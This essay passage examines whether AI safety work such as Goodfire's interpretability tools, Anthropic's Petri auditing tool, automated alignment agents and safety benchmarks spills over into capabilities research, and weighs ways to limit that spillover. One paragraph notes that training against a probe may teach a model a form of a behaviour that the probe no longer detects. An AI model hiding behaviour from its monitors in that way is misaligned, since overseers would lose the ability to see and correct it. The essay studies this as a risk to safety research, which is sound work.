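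Since 2025, using interpretability to build better models has become a business. Verdict's *Goodfire secures $50m funding to advance AI interpretability research* reports that Goodfire raised the money in 2025 from investors including Anthropic. Its platform, Ember, lets users access a model's internal workings to control the model's behaviour and improve its performance. In February 2026 the company raised another $150 million, according to PR Newswire's *AI Lab Goodfire Raises $150M at $1.25B Valuation*.

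Goodfire's approach to training, which it calls intentional design, aims to control what a model learns from each training example. The company advises against simply blocking an unwanted concept inside the model, because if the data reward learning the concept, the model will learn to represent it another way. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Don't Fight Backprop*, two Goodfire researchers described an early method for reducing hallucinations that combines reinforcement learning with probes, small programs that read a model's activations.

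Goodfire intends its tool to serve both safety and capabilities, so this is not a case of a safety tool being diverted. The company says that understanding models lets it make them "safer and more useful". AI companies have other ways to reduce hallucinations, so the interpretability method affects *c* only by what it adds to those. There seem to be no public figures on how many models customers have trained this way or how much the models improved.

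This kind of reuse could also make the tool less useful for safety research. If training penalises a behaviour that a probe detects, the model may stop the behaviour or learn a form of it that the probe misses. In the second case, the model would seem to have improved, but the probe would no longer work on it.

A more recent finding could serve both fields even more directly. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire published evidence that most neurons in large language models have one main function. Many researchers had believed in superposition, the idea that networks pack several unrelated concepts into each neuron, which would make the neurons very hard to interpret. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi considers Cammarata's work good and important but says some enthusiasts have oversold it.

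One reader of Wache's case study had predicted that a public solution to superposition would do more harm than good unless very capable AI was already close, in which case its short-term benefits for alignment would matter more. Cammarata's finding may be the best test of that prediction so far. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an essay about the finding, expresses hope that interpretability will help people steer models to be "more performant, reliable, and aligned". Better performance is a capabilities goal, but two months is too short to see who will use the finding and for what.

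Interpretability research has had few practical effects of any kind so far. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Actionable Interpretability* (2026) argues that most of it hasn't led to practical improvements outside the field. The small amount of spillover into capabilities is therefore only mildly reassuring, since methods good enough to help safety substantially may also be the first to do the same for capabilities.

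### Auditing tools and agent code

Even less evidence exists about the reuse of auditing tools. The early users that Anthropic named for Petri all do safety work, but that short list doesn't show who uses the tool now. No public figures seem to separate safety uses from others. Download counts wouldn't show how people use the tool either, since anyone can copy open-source code and replace the scoring without telling its makers.

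Wen and colleagues published the code for their automated alignment researchers, along with datasets, a workspace for the agents, and existing methods to compare against. To use the agents for capabilities research, someone would have to supply a new dataset and a new score. No data on reuse appear to be public, so we don't know whether anyone has done this.

The code probably wouldn't save a capabilities team much time. It mainly gives the agents a place to work, a forum and a way to submit results, and it doesn't prescribe a workflow. Most of the skill comes from Claude, which a capabilities team can already use. Many capabilities teams have also built similar systems.

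The methods the agents find may be more useful than the code. Training a strong model from a weak teacher's labels would help a company on any task where good labels are scarce. The unsuccessful trial on Claude Sonnet 4, for instance, used data on which chatbot replies people find more helpful, so a success would have improved the product as well as advancing alignment.

### Do safety benchmarks measure capability?

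If general ability raises a safety score, agents working to raise that score may end up doing capabilities research. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of whether safety scores rise with general ability. The title is their term for presenting capability gains as safety progress.

Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen capabilities benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the benchmarks on the same scale and found the weighted sum of scores on which the models differed most, known as the first principal component. It captured about 71% of the variation between models, so they used it as each model's capabilities score. They then ranked the models by that score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which ranges from −100% if one is the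 reverse of the other to 100% if they are identical.

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions used in oversight research | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Knowledge of ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving replies that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
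| Avoiding bias when a question is ambiguous | BBQ Ambiguous | −37.3% |
| Avoiding sycophancy | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

A higher score on any benchmark in the table means a safer model, so a negative correlation means that more capable models did worse. The capabilities benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and by that standard the first four benchmarks in the table are hard to distinguish from capabilities benchmarks. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely tied to capability.

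Their calibration example shows how a small choice can cause this. A calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. One common measure, the Brier score, adds the squared calibration error to a second term, *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is how often the model is right. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and another 60%, and each reports exactly that confidence. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first scores 0.09 and the second 0.24 (lower is better). The Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

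These correlations across models show that a developer can raise many safety scores just by building a stronger model, but not that safety research improves capabilities. A low correlation doesn't rule out spillover, because a method that makes models less sycophantic could still be useful for capabilities work.

Later studies mostly support the distinction Ren and colleagues cautiously suggested between what a model knows and how it tends to behave. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest when pressured to lie. In *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose to use dangerous capabilities, safety had a correlation of only about 0.10 with a widely used measure of general ability.

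Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, extended the question to agents. Models' scores on two knowledge tests correlated at 0.60 with how often they completed ordinary tasks. The scores' correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was −0.44 among 21 models, but only −0.16 when the researchers expanded the group to 40. For resisting jailbreaks, the correlation rose from 0.08 to 0.34. The samples are too small to tell whether those changes are real, and a correlation from one set of models may not hold for the next.

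The largest follow-up, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks that claim to measure the same thing often disagree. Some follow capability more closely than each other. Accuracy on BBQ, often the only bias result that companies publish, behaved more like a reasoning test than like other bias tests. Benchmarks with the same scoring format also resembled each other, especially when another AI model graded the answers. The scoring method may therefore explain some of the apparent link between two benchmarks, or the lack of one.

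Automated alignment research could use these results directly. Chen and colleagues already screened out methods that made a model clearly worse at general tasks. To check for spillover into capabilities, researchers would also have to look for methods that made it better. A method that greatly reduces deception without changing mathematics scores is a good candidate for open publication, but one that also raises those scores needs more thought.

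### Ways to limit spillover

Wache suggested sharing interpretability results privately among trusted researchers, and learning from how armed forces circulate research without making it public. Wache also thought keeping results private would have a very large downside, because open publication drives scientific progress.

Whether a tool should be kept private depends on how many safety researchers that would exclude. Suppose a tool makes safety research 20% faster and would make capabilities research 10% faster if it were public. Public release gives a speed-up ratio of 1.2/1.1, or about 1.09. Private release keeps *c* at 1, but only safety researchers in the trusted group benefit, so the group has to include more than about 45% of all safety researchers for private release to give a higher ratio. If the public tool would make capabilities research only 1% faster, the threshold rises to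 about 94%. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a tool like Petri, with little obvious use in capabilities research, should be public. Private release also preserves calendar time for clock-bound work, which is a reason to prefer it when the tool's effect on *c* would be large.

The researchers left out would mostly be students, academics and people at small nonprofits. Those included would include staff at AI companies, who work alongside capabilities teams and may find it hard to keep a useful method from those teams.

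Staged release, in which a trusted group gets the tool before everyone else, disadvantages outsiders less. They still lose time, and because new models appear every few months, a method that reaches them half a year late may have been tested only on models that are no longer used. The head start also helps little if capabilities teams can build the same tool within that period.

Developers can also remove some of a model's knowledge before releasing it. AE Studio (2026) describes research with Anthropic that keeps dangerous knowledge, such as advanced virology, in separate modules that developers can remove. Simulated attackers tried to train the knowledge back in and failed. This works for knowledge that most users don't need. Removing the skills that speed up capabilities research would be much harder, because safety researchers need the same skills to write code and train models.

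Another approach is to narrow the research itself. The reader who worried about superposition pointed out that the capabilities papers drew on Anthropic's exploratory work on understanding transformers in general, while a team that studied only models' values had produced a new way to change how models behave. The reader recommended choosing questions whose answers, if useful at all, would be useful for alignment. Another reader replied that broad research is more likely to uncover problems nobody knew to look for. This is a serious drawback of narrow research if Soares is right that the field still lacks its basic concepts.

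Narrow tools are especially limiting for outsiders. Users can replace Petri's instructions and scores, which makes it easier to misuse but also lets a small group with few engineers test a concern that Anthropic never thought of. A version with fixed scores would contribute less to capabilities research, but Anthropic would decide which concerns people could test.

Review before publication would let researchers judge each case separately, but the H3 episode suggests this would be hard. A reviewer of the work on induction heads would have had to foresee that someone would use its account of how models learn from a prompt to design a test for a different kind of network. A rule strict enough to stop that paper would stop most good interpretability research. One commenter on Wache's case study thought that interpretability was still far from dangerous and that serious barriers to publishing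 would be "toxic" to a young academic field. Company researchers could still read their colleagues' unpublished results, but outsiders depend on publications to learn about the work and to get jobs.

Ren and colleagues recommend an easier step, which is to report a safety benchmark's correlation with capabilities when publishing it. This keeps nothing secret, so it can't stop a determined capabilities team, but it lets funders and other researchers see what they are supporting. Desai and colleagues needed about 1,050 hours on advanced chips to collect their data, which would be a lot for a small group. They have published the results so that others can test a new benchmark on some of the same models with much less computing time.

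### Help in the other direction

Safety research also gains a lot from capabilities research. Every safety researcher who uses a coding agent benefits from work that companies did for other customers. Christiano's experience with debate is an older example, since the method needed larger models than were available at the time.

Better models can also make some safety work unnecessary. Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to leave problems that shrink as models improve, such as repeating common misconceptions, and to work on those that persist or get worse, which in their results include sycophancy and knowledge useful for weapons. This saves effort in a small field, provided that the correlations between capabilities and these problems still hold for the next models.

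Spillover in either direction brings *s* and *c* closer together, but there may be more of it in one direction than the other. Suppose tools built for safety add 20% to the pace of safety research, and a quarter of that gain reaches capabilities research. Suppose also that tools built for capabilities add 100% to the pace of capabilities research, and four-fifths of that gain reaches safety. Then *s* is 2.0, *c* is 2.05 and the speed-up ratio is about 0.98. Blocking all spillover from safety to capabilities would raise the ratio to 1. Giving safety researchers the full benefit of the capabilities tools would raise it to about 1.07.

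Blocking would lower *c*, giving clock-bound work about four more weeks before a capability that is six years away without tools. Better access adds no calendar time, but in this example it gets more safety research done before the capability arrives, and it doesn't require keeping anything from researchers outside the companies. The comparison would change if tools built for safety became as powerful as coding agents, or if more of their benefit reached capabilities research.
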